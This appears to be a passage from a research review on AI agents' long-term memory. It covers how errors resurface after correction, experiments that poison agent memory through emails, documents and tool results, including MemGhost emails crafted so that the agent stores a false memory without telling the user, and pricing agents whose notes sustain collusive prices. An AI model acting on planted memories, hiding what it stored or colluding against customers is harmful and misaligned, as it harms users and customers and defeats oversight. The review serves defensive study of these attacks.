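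Shortening a list of evidence can itself cause errors. When a note had no room for some purchases, Claude Opus 4.8 added up the rest and gave the partial sum as the full total in all 96 trials. When the note stated how many of the original items remained, Opus flagged the gap or declined in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama flagged it in only 6. An ordinary program can catch the gap without relying on the model that reads the note. Before storing a note, it recomputes the total from the note and compares it with the total from the full list. This check caught all 456 incomplete notes.

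Keeping both the evidence and the wrong conclusion in the note worked nearly as well as keeping the evidence alone. Llama recovered the right total in 95 per cent of cases, and two Claude models did so every time. The result was weaker in a less tidy test, where a small model summarised sessions of about 25 turns in which an inconspicuous rule, such as a rate or an exemption, determined an amount of money. As the size limit tightened, ordinary summaries lost the rule, and the share of successful corrections fell from 46 per cent to zero. When the model was told to keep whatever a reader would need to recompute the answer, the share stayed between 56 and 82 per cent. Even when the rule survived, readers succeeded only 58 per cent of the time on average, which Kwon attributes to the wrong conclusion beside it.

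Kwon also ran the arithmetic conversations through three existing memory systems, with Llama both writing and reading the memory. After a correction, Llama recovered the correct total in 38 per cent of cases with a running summary, in 9 per cent with Mem0, and least often with a vector search over the separate turns. The summary often omitted the purchases. Mem0 kept them but mixed them in with figures it had generated itself, and the search tended to return turns that repeated the wrong total. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the memory instead, the rate rose to 88 per cent with the summary but remained poor with Mem0.

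In most of Kwon's tasks, a short list of facts fully determines the answer, while the evidence behind a design decision is usually harder to list. However, a version of the test on a customer-service benchmark gave a similar result. Across eight models, agents chose the right action after a correction in 76 per cent of trials when the memory kept the original request, and in 6 per cent when it kept only the conclusion. In all these tests, a message told the agent that something was wrong. Keeping the evidence makes a correction possible, but something still has to prompt the agent to look at it.

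Jiang and colleagues tested a system that did this automatically. After each answer, it checked whether the memory supported the facts it needed, and if a record seemed faulty, it rewrote the record from the original conversation. Accuracy on questions about conflicting information rose from 45.7 to 72.8 per cent. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.9 points, because the system corrected 94 wrong answers but made 44 right ones wrong.

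### Deleting a wrong entry or checking it

Deleting a wrong entry may leave the agent without a fact it needs. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to overwrite a code branch's history by force. A stored record says the branch is unprotected, but the project has since protected it. Deleting the record removes the false claim but leaves the agent with no warning that the branch is protected. With a corrected record, the agent can open a request for review instead.

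StateWise makes such corrections before the agent acts. Each record has a key, a value, a time, a scope and a provenance field. The software proceeds in four steps:

1. It removes or changes one record, keeps everything else the same, and asks the agent to plan again. If the planned action changes, the record matters to the decision.
2. It checks that record against the current repository or computer. If the record concerns a developer's intention, which no program can look up, it asks the developer.
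3. It stores the corrected value for the tasks to which the evidence applies, and keeps the old record and the evidence as history.
4. The agent plans again, and a separate check decides whether the new action may go ahead. If the software cannot settle an important record, the agent stops.

To compare deleting a record with replacing it, Peng and colleagues ran 150 coding cases with the important record correct, wrong or removed, and changed nothing else. The agent should act in 125 of the cases and stop in the other 25. The runs without the record tested whether deleting a misleading record is enough or whether the agent also loses information it needs. With the wrong record in place, an ordinary agent handled 38.7 per cent of cases correctly and safely. With StateWise, the figure was 93.3 per cent, and the agent took no unsafe actions.

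Replacing the record can't account for the whole gain, because StateWise also asks developers questions and checks the final action. The benchmark also selects for cases where one record matters, so the ordinary agent's failure rate is weak evidence of how often it would fail in everyday work. To study everyday work, Peng and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 possible cases in which an agent kept using old information despite evidence that it no longer applied. A model proposed these cases, and the cited turns and their order were then checked, but this doesn't prove that the cases were failures.

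The wrong records in this benchmark had the same fields as the correct ones. The software used these fields to determine what to check and how widely to apply a correction, but the correction itself came from the repository or the developer.

### How a deleted rule can return

Correcting one entry may still leave its effects in the memory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call error reproduction, in which an error reappears in a new stored abstraction after shaping the events that the agent summarises. For example, suppose a household robot stores a mistaken rule that it must search every cupboard before it uses the microwave:

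1. The robot reads the rule and searches the cupboards before heating some food. The task still succeeds, and the robot saves a record of the run.
2. Someone notices the rule and deletes it.
3. The robot later looks for lessons in its successful runs. Many of them include a search of the cupboards, so it writes the rule again.

Ordinary error propagation requires only that the agent read the old rule. Here the rule is gone, and an accurate record of past behaviour brings it back. If $S$ is the set of stored rules and $M$ the set of recorded runs, deleting the rule $s_0$ gives

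$$S_{\text{after}} = S_{\text{before}} \setminus \{s_0\}, \qquad M_{\text{after}} = M_{\text{before}}.$$

The runs stay as they were, and so do any other rules that the agent had already derived from them.

Wang and colleagues break the chance that one round of summarising brings back a bad rule by this route into three factors:

$$P(\text{bad rule returns}) = q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the agent had read a bad rule in at least one of the summarised runs, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new rule is then also bad, and $\eta$ is the chance that the memory accepts it. With invented values of 50, 40 and 50 per cent, the chance of a return is 10 per cent per round. If the rounds were independent and the values stayed the same, the chance of at least one return in 20 rounds would be 88 per cent ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). A team can lower $q$ by leaving affected runs out of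 the summary, or lower $\eta$ by reviewing new rules before storing them.

The main experiment compared four kinds of memory. One stored trajectories, which are records of the agent's actions and what it observed. Another stored abstractions, meaning rules and summaries, and a third stored both. The fourth stored only trajectories, wrote fresh guidance from them when a task called for it, and discarded the guidance afterwards. Wang and colleagues call this design Anti-Persistence. Each agent worked through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The model Qwen3-Coder-Next had these success rates:

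| What the memory kept | Household tasks | Online shopping | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 84.4% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| Abstractions | 84.7% | 38.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 81.9% | 47.0% | 36.3% |
| Trajectories, with guidance discarded after use | 96.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |

The rates, averaged over three models and all three sets of tasks, were 53.5 per cent for trajectories, 49.0 for abstractions, 49.3 for both and 59.9 for discarded guidance. Adding abstractions to the trajectories therefore made the agents perform worse, even though they had more information.

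The model Gemma-4-31B did not always follow this pattern. On the science tasks, it did best when it kept both trajectories and guidance (56.3 per cent, against 54.1 with the guidance discarded), but the second figure varied by about 6 points between runs, so neither design was clearly better. Gemma also did better on the shopping tasks with both kinds of memory than with trajectories alone.

The design that discards guidance also has a selector, which uses past results to decide whether the agent reads the trajectories directly or gets a plan, a set of useful actions or a list of mistakes to avoid. The selector may explain part of the design's lead over plain trajectories, so Wang and colleagues ran a narrower comparison. Both agents wrote guidance for the current task, but only one stored it for later. Storing it lowered success in all four tests, by 3.3 and 6.7 points for Qwen and by 12.3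 and 28.0 points for Llama-4-Scout.

These results show that stored rules often hurt, but not that they hurt because agents reproduced earlier errors. To investigate that, Wang and colleagues looked at the ancestry of the rules. They flagged a rule if agents succeeded less often on the tasks where they retrieved it. In most of six settings, rules descended from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both parent and descendant look bad. The analysis also lacks the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the gaps are. Planting a bad rule, deleting it and counting how often it returned would be a much stronger test.

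Correct rules can still help. On 30 tasks in simulated apps, Qwen succeeded 23 per cent of the time without stored skills, 40 per cent with correct ones and 20 per cent with incorrect ones. Screening also helped in one case. When GPT-5.5 reviewed new rules before storage, the agent that kept only abstractions improved from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent at shopping. But adding the screened rules to the design that discards guidance lowered its success from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. Teams have reason to keep the original runs and rebuild rules from them, but an independently tested rule may be worth storing.

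### Reliability labels

One possible remedy is to label each entry by its source or reliability, so the agent can discount the doubtful ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested this in a memory store that never deletes records. The agent reads a random sample of records, answers a question and writes its answer back as a new record.

Suppose the store has $n$ records, a share $f$ of them false, and the agent's next record is false with probability $g$. The expected change in the false share is

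$$\frac{fn + g}{n+1} - f = \frac{g-f}{n+1}.$$

If 40 per cent of the records in a store are false, that share rises when the agent writes false records 60 per cent of the time and falls when it writes them 20 per cent of the time. The more false records the agent reads, the more likely it is to copy one, which pushes the store towards an extreme. Most stores ended up either largely clean or almost entirely false, and the first few steps usually determined which. This suggests checking the earliest entries in a new project's memory most carefully.

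Labels showing where a record came from made no difference unless they correlated with the truth. If 70 per cent of true entries and 70 per cent of false entries are labelled "verified", for example, an agent learns nothing from the label about whether an entry is true. When most records were false, a rule that admitted only consistent entries made the problem worse. It favoured more false records, and their share rose to about 99 per cent with every model.

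The exact rates depend on the set-up. When Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity instead of sampling them at random, the share of runs that ended almost entirely false changed by 50 percentage points. Models also resisted false records better when they knew the fact well. When every record they read was false, they copied the falsehood 71 per cent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 per cent for those they knew best. Project decisions are usually private to a team, so a model has little prior knowledge to protect it from false records of them.

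OpenClaw's label for untrusted web pages may still help against deliberate poisoning, because attackers often have to use such sources. It doesn't help with honest mistakes by the agent or the owner, because those carry a trusted label.

### Consequences for flat files and structured records

Two studies varied the memory's structure directly. Xiao and colleagues compared a running text with separate entries, and Kwon compared a running summary, Mem0 and vector search. In both studies the versions differed in several ways, including how entries were divided and how much the agent read. Kwon's main tests varied only the content of short plain-text notes. Wang and colleagues varied which kind of content lasted, and Xiong and colleagues varied what entered and left the memory. Jiang, Peng and Chen, each with colleagues, planted errors or tested remedies within particular systems. None of the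 studies planted the same error in both a MEMORY.md file and a typed record with sources and supersession links. The results are therefore evidence for particular properties of a memory, which either format may have or lack.

Structured records and flat memory files can both keep evidence, though a source field makes an omission easier to spot. A field that names incident report 14 helps only if the agent can open the report. If someone has deleted the report, the typed entry is as hard to correct as Kwon's note, which gives only the total.

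The experiments by Jiang and colleagues suggest that a wrong value does the most damage when nothing else in memory contradicts it. This complicates the argument, drawn from human records, for storing each fact in one place. Extra copies of the same note would not help, because they would repeat the error. It is better to keep one current entry and a separate source that the agent did not write, such as the code, a test result or a command log.

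Structured records have a clearer advantage in tracing what came from a wrong entry. If each new entry lists the entries the agent had read, software can find every possible descendant of a bad one. When an agent loads a whole flat file, every new line could descend from any earlier line, so such a list would barely narrow the search. The list is shorter if the agent reads only a few entries, but it still shows what the agent read, not what influenced it. The test in StateWise, which removes one entry and has the agent plan again, can narrow the list further and would also work on single lines of a text file.

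In the payment example, suppose the team learns that interface A never charged anyone twice. With a flat file, someone can change the line back to A and search the text for notes about double charging, but the search may miss a note that words the claim differently. With a structured record, the team can add a decision that supersedes D2, list the sessions that loaded D2 and review what the agents wrote in them. The team should also rebuild any summaries that drew on those sessions, leaving out the false claim. The code the agents wrote for interface B stays in the project until someone changes it, and an agent that reads it may again conclude that the team prefers B.

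## Experiments that poison an agent's memory

A poisoning attack can fail at storage, at retrieval or when the agent decides whether to act. If the poisoned entry has a 90 per cent chance of being stored, a 50 per cent chance of then being retrieved and a 40 per cent chance of then being acted on, the attack has an 18 per cent chance of changing a given later task. Attackers have tried to poison the memory of real products, but experiments show more clearly which steps an attack passed and where it failed.

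### What the attacker can reach

Two early attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, assumed considerable access. In AgentPoison, the attacker could write entries directly into the memory. In MINJA, the attacker could only talk to the agent, but the resulting entries had to end up in a memory that the victim also used. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) object in *MemPoison* that both attacks assumed the malicious text would be stored, while many systems keep only what a model judges important and often reword it. Their attack also works through conversation, but it disguises its key phrase as a name, which rewording tends to preserve. It succeeded in up to 95 per cent of cases. In most newer experiments, the attacker has less access and controls only one email, web page or document that the agent reads during ordinary work.

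The three steps also interfere with one another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested four attacks of this newer kind on four memory systems. Rewording the hostile text to match likely future searches reduced the share that reached memory from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. The memory systems' own rewriting then reduced retrieval from 93.1 per cent for the original text to 77.9 per cent for the stored version. Changing how a system writes to memory can therefore change retrieval too, which makes it hard to test one step at a time. Attackers can tune their text against all three steps together. An attack that Zang and colleagues built this way still changed agents' behaviour in 41 to 66 per cent of cases under eight defences.

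### Four ways into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which outside content gets into long-term memory:

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself |
| Standing policy | Incoming text that seems to fit the agent's instruction to save useful information | The model's judgement |
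| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary |
| Skill writing | A finished task that seems worth repeating | The model's account of the steps |

Only the first channel needs text that looks like a command. In the payment example, fake documentation might state that interface A charges customers twice. An agent told to save useful facts may store this claim. If it keeps a structured record, it may even enter a decision to switch to B and cite the documentation as the source. Repeating a claim in several documents before compaction can make it seem important. A harmful step that the agent took once can end up in a saved skill, and the agent then repeats it as part of its routine.

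### Two agents with different rules

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, and ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Both agents used the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a judge model checked whether the false content was in memory. If it was, the researchers made a related request in a new session to see whether the entry affected the agent.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: took effect if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: took effect if stored |
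|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for a routine reply from the user | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

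The success rate for the whole chain is about 43 per cent on Hermes and 5 per cent on OpenClaw, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results.

One likely reason is how the agents load memory. Hermes copies its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw, according to Dash and colleagues, reads memory only when the model runs a search. But the agents also write memory differently. Hermes saves information more freely and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. This affects both comparisons, because each agent's second rate covers only the attacks it stored, and Hermes stored many that OpenClaw did not. The experiment therefore can't show how much loading and writing each contributed to the difference. Planting identical entries in both agents would isolate the effect of loading.

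The rates may also differ in deployment. OpenClaw now loads MEMORY.md at the start of a session, so an agent would see a false entry in that file without searching for it. In the email, chat and web tasks, the agents received the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, which may have made it easier to resist.

Dash and colleagues also tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large model to inspect incoming text, and it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless texts. It caught 84 per cent of the attacks that used commands or repetition, but only 42.5 per cent of the less conspicuous attacks, which used plausible false facts, false records of success and harmful skills. After retraining on memory attacks, another detector, PIGuard, caught 48 per cent of the first group and 47 per cent of the second.

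Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even wider gap. As the detector, GPT-5.4-mini caught 85 per cent of hostile messages worded as orders but only 6 per cent of those worded as descriptions or polite requests. A false statement about a payment interface can read exactly like a true one, so a detector that sees only the text has little basis for telling them apart.

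### Five memory systems under the same attack

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of memory architectures. It tests the same agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, with five different memory systems. The agent worked through a series of office, travel, banking or chat tasks, with a fresh context window for each. The attacker's only action was to place an attack in one tool result during the first task. The main measure is reach, the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

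| Memory system | Attack stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed when retrieved | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora (facts linked to full episodes) | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta (core memory and searchable archives) | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti (graph of relations) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

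Reach is the product of two other columns:

$$\text{reach} = \text{retrieval rate} \times \text{reach given retrieval}$$

$$\text{A-MEM: } 0.898 \times 0.234 = 0.210 \qquad \text{Graphiti: } 0.334 \times 0.232 = 0.078$$

A-MEM and Graphiti both stored nearly every attack, and the agent followed retrieved hostile content about equally often with either system. The difference in retrieval rates therefore accounts for almost the whole gap in reach. If Graphiti had matched A-MEM's retrieval rate of 0.898 and the agent had still followed the content at Graphiti's rate of 0.232, Graphiti's reach would have been the product of the two, or about 21 per cent.

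Graphiti keeps the full text of each session but returns only short extracted statements of relations. In one banking run, it stored the attack word for word, but the statements it returned omitted the attack. This protected the agent even though nothing checked where the content came from. Mem0's extraction step instead dropped many attacks before storage, and the agent followed the remaining ones less often.

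Each system kept its usual search settings, which ranged from five results in A-MEM to 20 in Mem0. The experiment therefore compares whole products and doesn't isolate the effect of using a graph.

### How the ranking changes

Yang and colleagues next had an attacking model tune the hostile text to each memory system. The model received a description of the system, tried different wordings in a separate simulated environment and revised them according to the results. In another test, the agent's tasks came from all four areas, and it started either with an empty memory or with about 48 earlier harmless conversations. The table shows reach in each case:

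| Memory system | Ordinary attack | Tuned attack | Mixed tasks, empty memory | Mixed tasks, harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Letta moved from third place to the most vulnerable, and then to the only system on which the attack never worked. Tuning raised its retrieval rate only from 65 to 72 per cent, but it raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the retrieved content from 24 to 64 per cent. Letta also shows the agent its core memory in every task, so an attack that gets in there can keep working for a long time.

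The harmless history had the opposite effect, cutting Letta's retrieval rate in the mixed tasks from 56 to 8 per cent. The agent ignored the little hostile content it retrieved. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory. When the tuned attack arrived halfway through a series of tasks from one area, Letta's reach was 7 per cent instead of 46, while Mem0's was 25 instead of 21.

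A new project's memory may therefore be most exposed in its first sessions, when it holds little else. But Letta's zero is weak evidence that a full memory is safe, because the attacking model had practised only on memories that started empty. Graphiti's reach was more consistently low. With tuned attacks on tasks from a single area, it was the lowest of the five systems for each of the four models tested.

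Tuned attacks also left more copies of hostile entries. An agent that follows a hostile entry can restate it in its notes on that session. With the ordinary attack on Letta, 23 per cent of the tasks that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one later copy, compared with 54 per cent with the tuned attack. Deleting the first entry would not have removed those copies. The same is true of honest errors that agents reproduce from their own records.

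### False memories that wait for the right request

A poisoned entry can go unused for weeks until someone asks about its subject. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning. In their experiments, a document causes an assistant to store an invented fact about its user, such as a favourite brand or a standing wish to upload files to a certain address. They tested 700 pairs of documents and false memories on six models. The ranges below run from the least to the most affected model.

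| Step | False preferences and beliefs | False instructions for tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, when the model writes its own memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Stored, when separate software writes the memory | 14–86% | 5.5–82.5% |
| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Acted on once retrieved, related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
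| All three steps, related request | 41–74% | 3–66% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 60 to 89 per cent figure, which applies only when retrieval succeeds. The last row is a better guide to the overall risk, though it assumes the user makes a related request.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest storage rate in every condition, and when it wrote its own memory it stored only 6.5 per cent of the false instructions for tool use. But once such instructions were in its context, it acted on them in 60 per cent of related tasks. The model resisted mostly when writing to memory, so it would offer much less protection if a weaker model had already poisoned that memory. The surrounding software also affected what was stored. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false preference in a set-up modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer when the documents and memory tools followed the style of Claude or Gemini.

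Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated 25 of their successful attacks by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories. The result confirms that the weakness exists in deployed products, but it doesn't measure how common the weakness is, because these attacks had already worked in the laboratory.

### A single email that the agent does not mention

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent stores a false memory, does not reveal this in its visible reply, and acts on the memory in a later session. The second condition matters because a user who sees an agent save something odd can delete it. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. Zhang and colleagues trained a model called MemGhost to write these emails, using a local imitation of a personal agent as the target.

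On 56 test cases, MemGhost succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time with OpenClaw and GPT-5.4 when the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, with no user present. It succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time when the user had asked the agent to check the inbox. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4 per cent for scheduled checks and 48.2 per cent for requested ones. Five simpler attacks written by hand never succeeded with either model.

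These rates are probably higher than they would be for false memories in general. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which a memory planted directly in OpenClaw changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. This removed the cases in which a stored memory was most likely to have no effect, at least for that model.

One of their tests compared memory formats by replacing OpenClaw's text files with Mem0, a vector store. In scheduled runs, the attack succeeded in 48 of 56 cases with Mem0, compared with 49 with the text files. Moving the same content into a vector store therefore gave practically no protection.

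The most effective countermeasure was a sentence in the user's request that asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. With OpenClaw and GPT-5.4, full success fell from 75.0 to 1.8 per cent, because the agent nearly always disclosed the attempt. But the agent still stored the false memory in 68 per cent of cases, so the user had to read the report and remove the entry. This is a weakness, because people in the list experiments often missed changes to their own notes. The measure also depends on a user being there to ask, which is not the case in scheduled runs.

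### Controls on what the agent stores

Some defences act when the assistant writes to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues added instructions that told the assistant not to form memories from outside content, and refined their wording automatically. With Kimi-K2.6, the storage rate for false preferences and beliefs fell from 95 to 6 per cent, but an attack tuned against the new instructions raised it to 65 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same instructions kept the rate at zero even against the tuned attack. The assistants still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

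Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, imposes some structure on each entry before storage. In its middle setting, a model gives four scores between 0 and 1: origin *o* (higher for trusted sources), trust *r*, type *t* (1 for an instruction, 0 for a fact) and usefulness *u*. Fixed rules then compute

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

and admit the entry if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$. Take an instruction from an untrusted email with an origin score of 0.2. Its vulnerability score is $V = 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, so the rules reject it. If the attacker rewords it as a fact, then $V = 0$ whatever the source. A fact that seems essential gets $U = 0.6$ even with no trust at all, so the rules admit it. This gap may help explain why the setting still let in at least 71 per cent of the descriptive attacks with GPT-5.4-mini. Typed fields do little good if the decision rule treats every fact as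 harmless.

In the strictest setting, one model scores each entry against a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour, and a second model reviews the scores. This setting let through an average of 15 per cent of attacks with three of the models, but 77 per cent with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues then added a second screen when the agent retrieved memories. With both screens, the full attack chain succeeded in fewer than 12 per cent of cases on average with the three stronger models and in 20 per cent with Llama.

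In the agent studied most closely, the defence slightly reduced the overlap between the agent's answers and the reference answers, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with most models. But none of the attackers knew about the defence, and the Kimi result shows how much such knowledge can matter.

### Separating what is remembered from what is obeyed

A memory can also keep doubtful content but stop the agent from acting on it. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, divide OpenClaw's memory into a policy that only the user writes, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. Each part of the agent has limited access:

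1. An observer reads outside content and records its claims, with their source, in the untrusted zone. It can't take outward actions.
2. A gatekeeper compares each claim with the policy and the trusted zone, and promotes only claims that they support.
3. A planner and an executor do the user's work. They read the policy and the trusted zone but never the untrusted one.

The test attacks tried to add a hidden recipient to emails, copy chat messages to another channel, or redirect the agent to a false source of information. Without a defence, they succeeded in 372 of 480 trials across four models. With ZoneClaw, they succeeded in 6, and the agent completed the user's task in 458. In the 120 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, no attack succeeded, although 119 of the false claims remained in the untrusted zone.

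Ma and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using 60 trials for each version:

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 50 |
| No distinction between zones | 39 |
| Zones, but every claim goes into the trusted zone | 34 |
| Zones and gatekeeper, but no comparison with trusted content | 5 |
| Full system | 0 |

Separate zones gave little protection unless something controlled movement between them. The version without the comparison let 46 of 60 false claims into the trusted zone. It looks better than it was because the agent happened not to carry out most of them.

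Two attacks designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw also failed in all 30 trials. One planted fake approvals, and the other split the claim into harmless-looking pieces. But both used the same email task and model. The prototype enforces its separation through prompts and lists of permitted tools, not through the operating system, so an attacker who got past those limits would face no further barrier.

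One drawback of ZoneClaw is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fewer of the tasks that an attack would not itself have spoiled, 55 of 60 compared with 59 of 60 without it. In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted all the harmless facts, but everyday work may be harder. For example, trusted memory may contain nothing to confirm a new supplier's true bank details.

### Keeping the origin attached

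The evidence from copied medical notes suggested that an origin label helps only if it survives every rewrite. Louck (2026) tested this in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* by passing hostile content through a summary, the agent's own restatement or a seemingly independent confirmation. A defence that scored how trustworthy the content looked let 68 per cent of these attacks through. A defence that tracked each entry's origins resisted false confirmations but failed against summaries and restatements, and 47 per cent of attacks succeeded.

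Under Louck's own method, permission to act depends on the content's original source and does not grow when the agent rewrites the content. The method stopped every direct and laundered attack on eight models and still allowed the legitimate actions in two control tests.

The label must also be genuine. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that an origin check reduced successful injections from about 80 per cent to zero on small models, but that forged origins weakened the check.

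Using origin only to rank search results works much less well. Suppose the software adds a bonus $w$ to the similarity score of every trusted entry. An untrusted entry with similarity $s_u$ then beats a trusted one with similarity $s_t$ only if

$$s_u > s_t + w.$$

If most similarity scores lie between 0.6 and 0.8, adding a bonus of 0.01 to the scores of trusted entries changes almost nothing, while adding 0.3 ranks every trusted entry above every untrusted one, regardless of relevance. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found no useful setting between these extremes. The ranking either gave no detectable protection or pushed out all the memories needed to answer 120 questions, which cut accuracy to about 4 per cent. Blocking an untrusted entry from authorising a payment is more precise than hiding it from every search.

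### The cost when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence also has to be judged on how it affects the agent's work when there is no attack. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran several defences without attacks and detected no loss of accuracy. The margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points, so a small loss is still possible. Using all four defences together increased token use by 4.5 per cent.

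The accuracy figures do not reflect some mistakes. A screen applied at retrieval withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of questions, and a blind review of 50 of the withheld memories found that only two had been withheld for good reason. The provenance checks never blocked anything, so they did no harm in this test. They could do more harm in a project that depends on information from customers or public websites.

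*MemoryDojo* didn't test any defences, including the "shadow memory" method it cites, so it doesn't show which of its five memory systems would be easiest to protect or what trade-offs protecting each would involve.

### The missing test of a project record

Graphiti's low reach is not evidence that structured project records resist poisoning, because a graph store lacks the rules a governed project record would have about who may enter or retire a decision, and on what evidence. ZoneClaw comes closest to such a record, with its sources, trust levels and gatekeeper, but it has no typed decisions or supersession links. None of these experiments attacked a record that combined all these features.

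Supersession links could make a planted false entry more harmful. In a vector store, a false entry is stored alongside the true one, and the agent may see both. In a record like PROJECTMEM, a false decision marked as replacing D2 would remove D2 from the summary that agents read, and the software, working as designed, would present only the false decision as current. A flat file has a similar weakness if the agent overwrites the true line, but if the agent only adds a false line, the true one stays in view.

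The record would keep D2, so a person who noticed the change could find and restore it. A rule that an entry can retire another only if its source has at least as much authority as the other entry's source would protect the record better. A claim from a web page could then enter the record as a note or an open issue, but could not replace a decision based on the team's own incident report.

Researchers could plant the same false claim in a flat file, in a typed record that anyone can change, and in a typed record with a rule restricting changes, while keeping the agent, model and loading rule the same. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the typed format, and comparing the last two would show the effect of restricting changes. The trials should also include true changes from outside sources, since blocking them would leave agents working from outdated decisions.

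## Experiments on memory and collusion between agents

An ordinary history of past dealings can be enough for agents to collude without a secret code. If two agents once skipped a check and nothing went wrong, their notes contain a precedent for skipping it again and their justification at the time. Each agent also has reason to expect the other to agree. Most of the evidence comes from agents that set prices and from pairs of agents that check each other's work.

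### Pricing agents that keep notes

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. Every period, it also rewrote two flat text files, PLANS.txt and INSIGHTS.txt, and read them in the next period. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions set long-run profit as the goal without mentioning collusion.

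For a product that cost $1 to make, the competitive price was about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about $1.92. When the instructions stressed profit, the agents earned close to monopoly profits. When the instructions pointed out that a lower price sells more, the average price was still $1.69. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, and the average price was $1.79.

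To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned finished runs to an earlier period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and emptied its insights file. The agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by about the same amount. Emptying the insights file may have had some effect, but it can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

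The written plans therefore influenced prices, but prices might have stayed high without them. In another test, Fish and colleagues erased the notes between periods, but that market had only one seller, which had no one to collude with. The agent found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with its notes and in 6 of 12 without them, so the notes helped it set prices well.

These agents also served their own firms faithfully, and customers bore the cost. Fish and colleagues call any such outcome "algorithmic collusion" if nobody designed it, so their use of the term doesn't require an agreement to break a rule.

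### Why a history of prices matters

Economists usually explain lasting high prices by the threat of retaliation. Suppose a firm earns $\pi_c$ per period while both firms keep prices high, $\pi_d$ in the one period when it undercuts its rival, and $\pi_n$ per period after the rival responds and both charge the competitive price. If the firm values next period's profit at $d$ times this period's, it gains nothing by undercutting when

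$$\frac{\pi_c}{1-d} \ge \pi_d + \frac{d\,\pi_n}{1-d}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad d \ge \frac{\pi_d-\pi_c}{\pi_d-\pi_n}.$$

With invented profits of 10, 14 and 6, $d$ must be at least 0.5. The calculation assumes that the rival notices the undercutting, but a rival with no record of past prices may miss it, which makes the threat a weaker deterrent.

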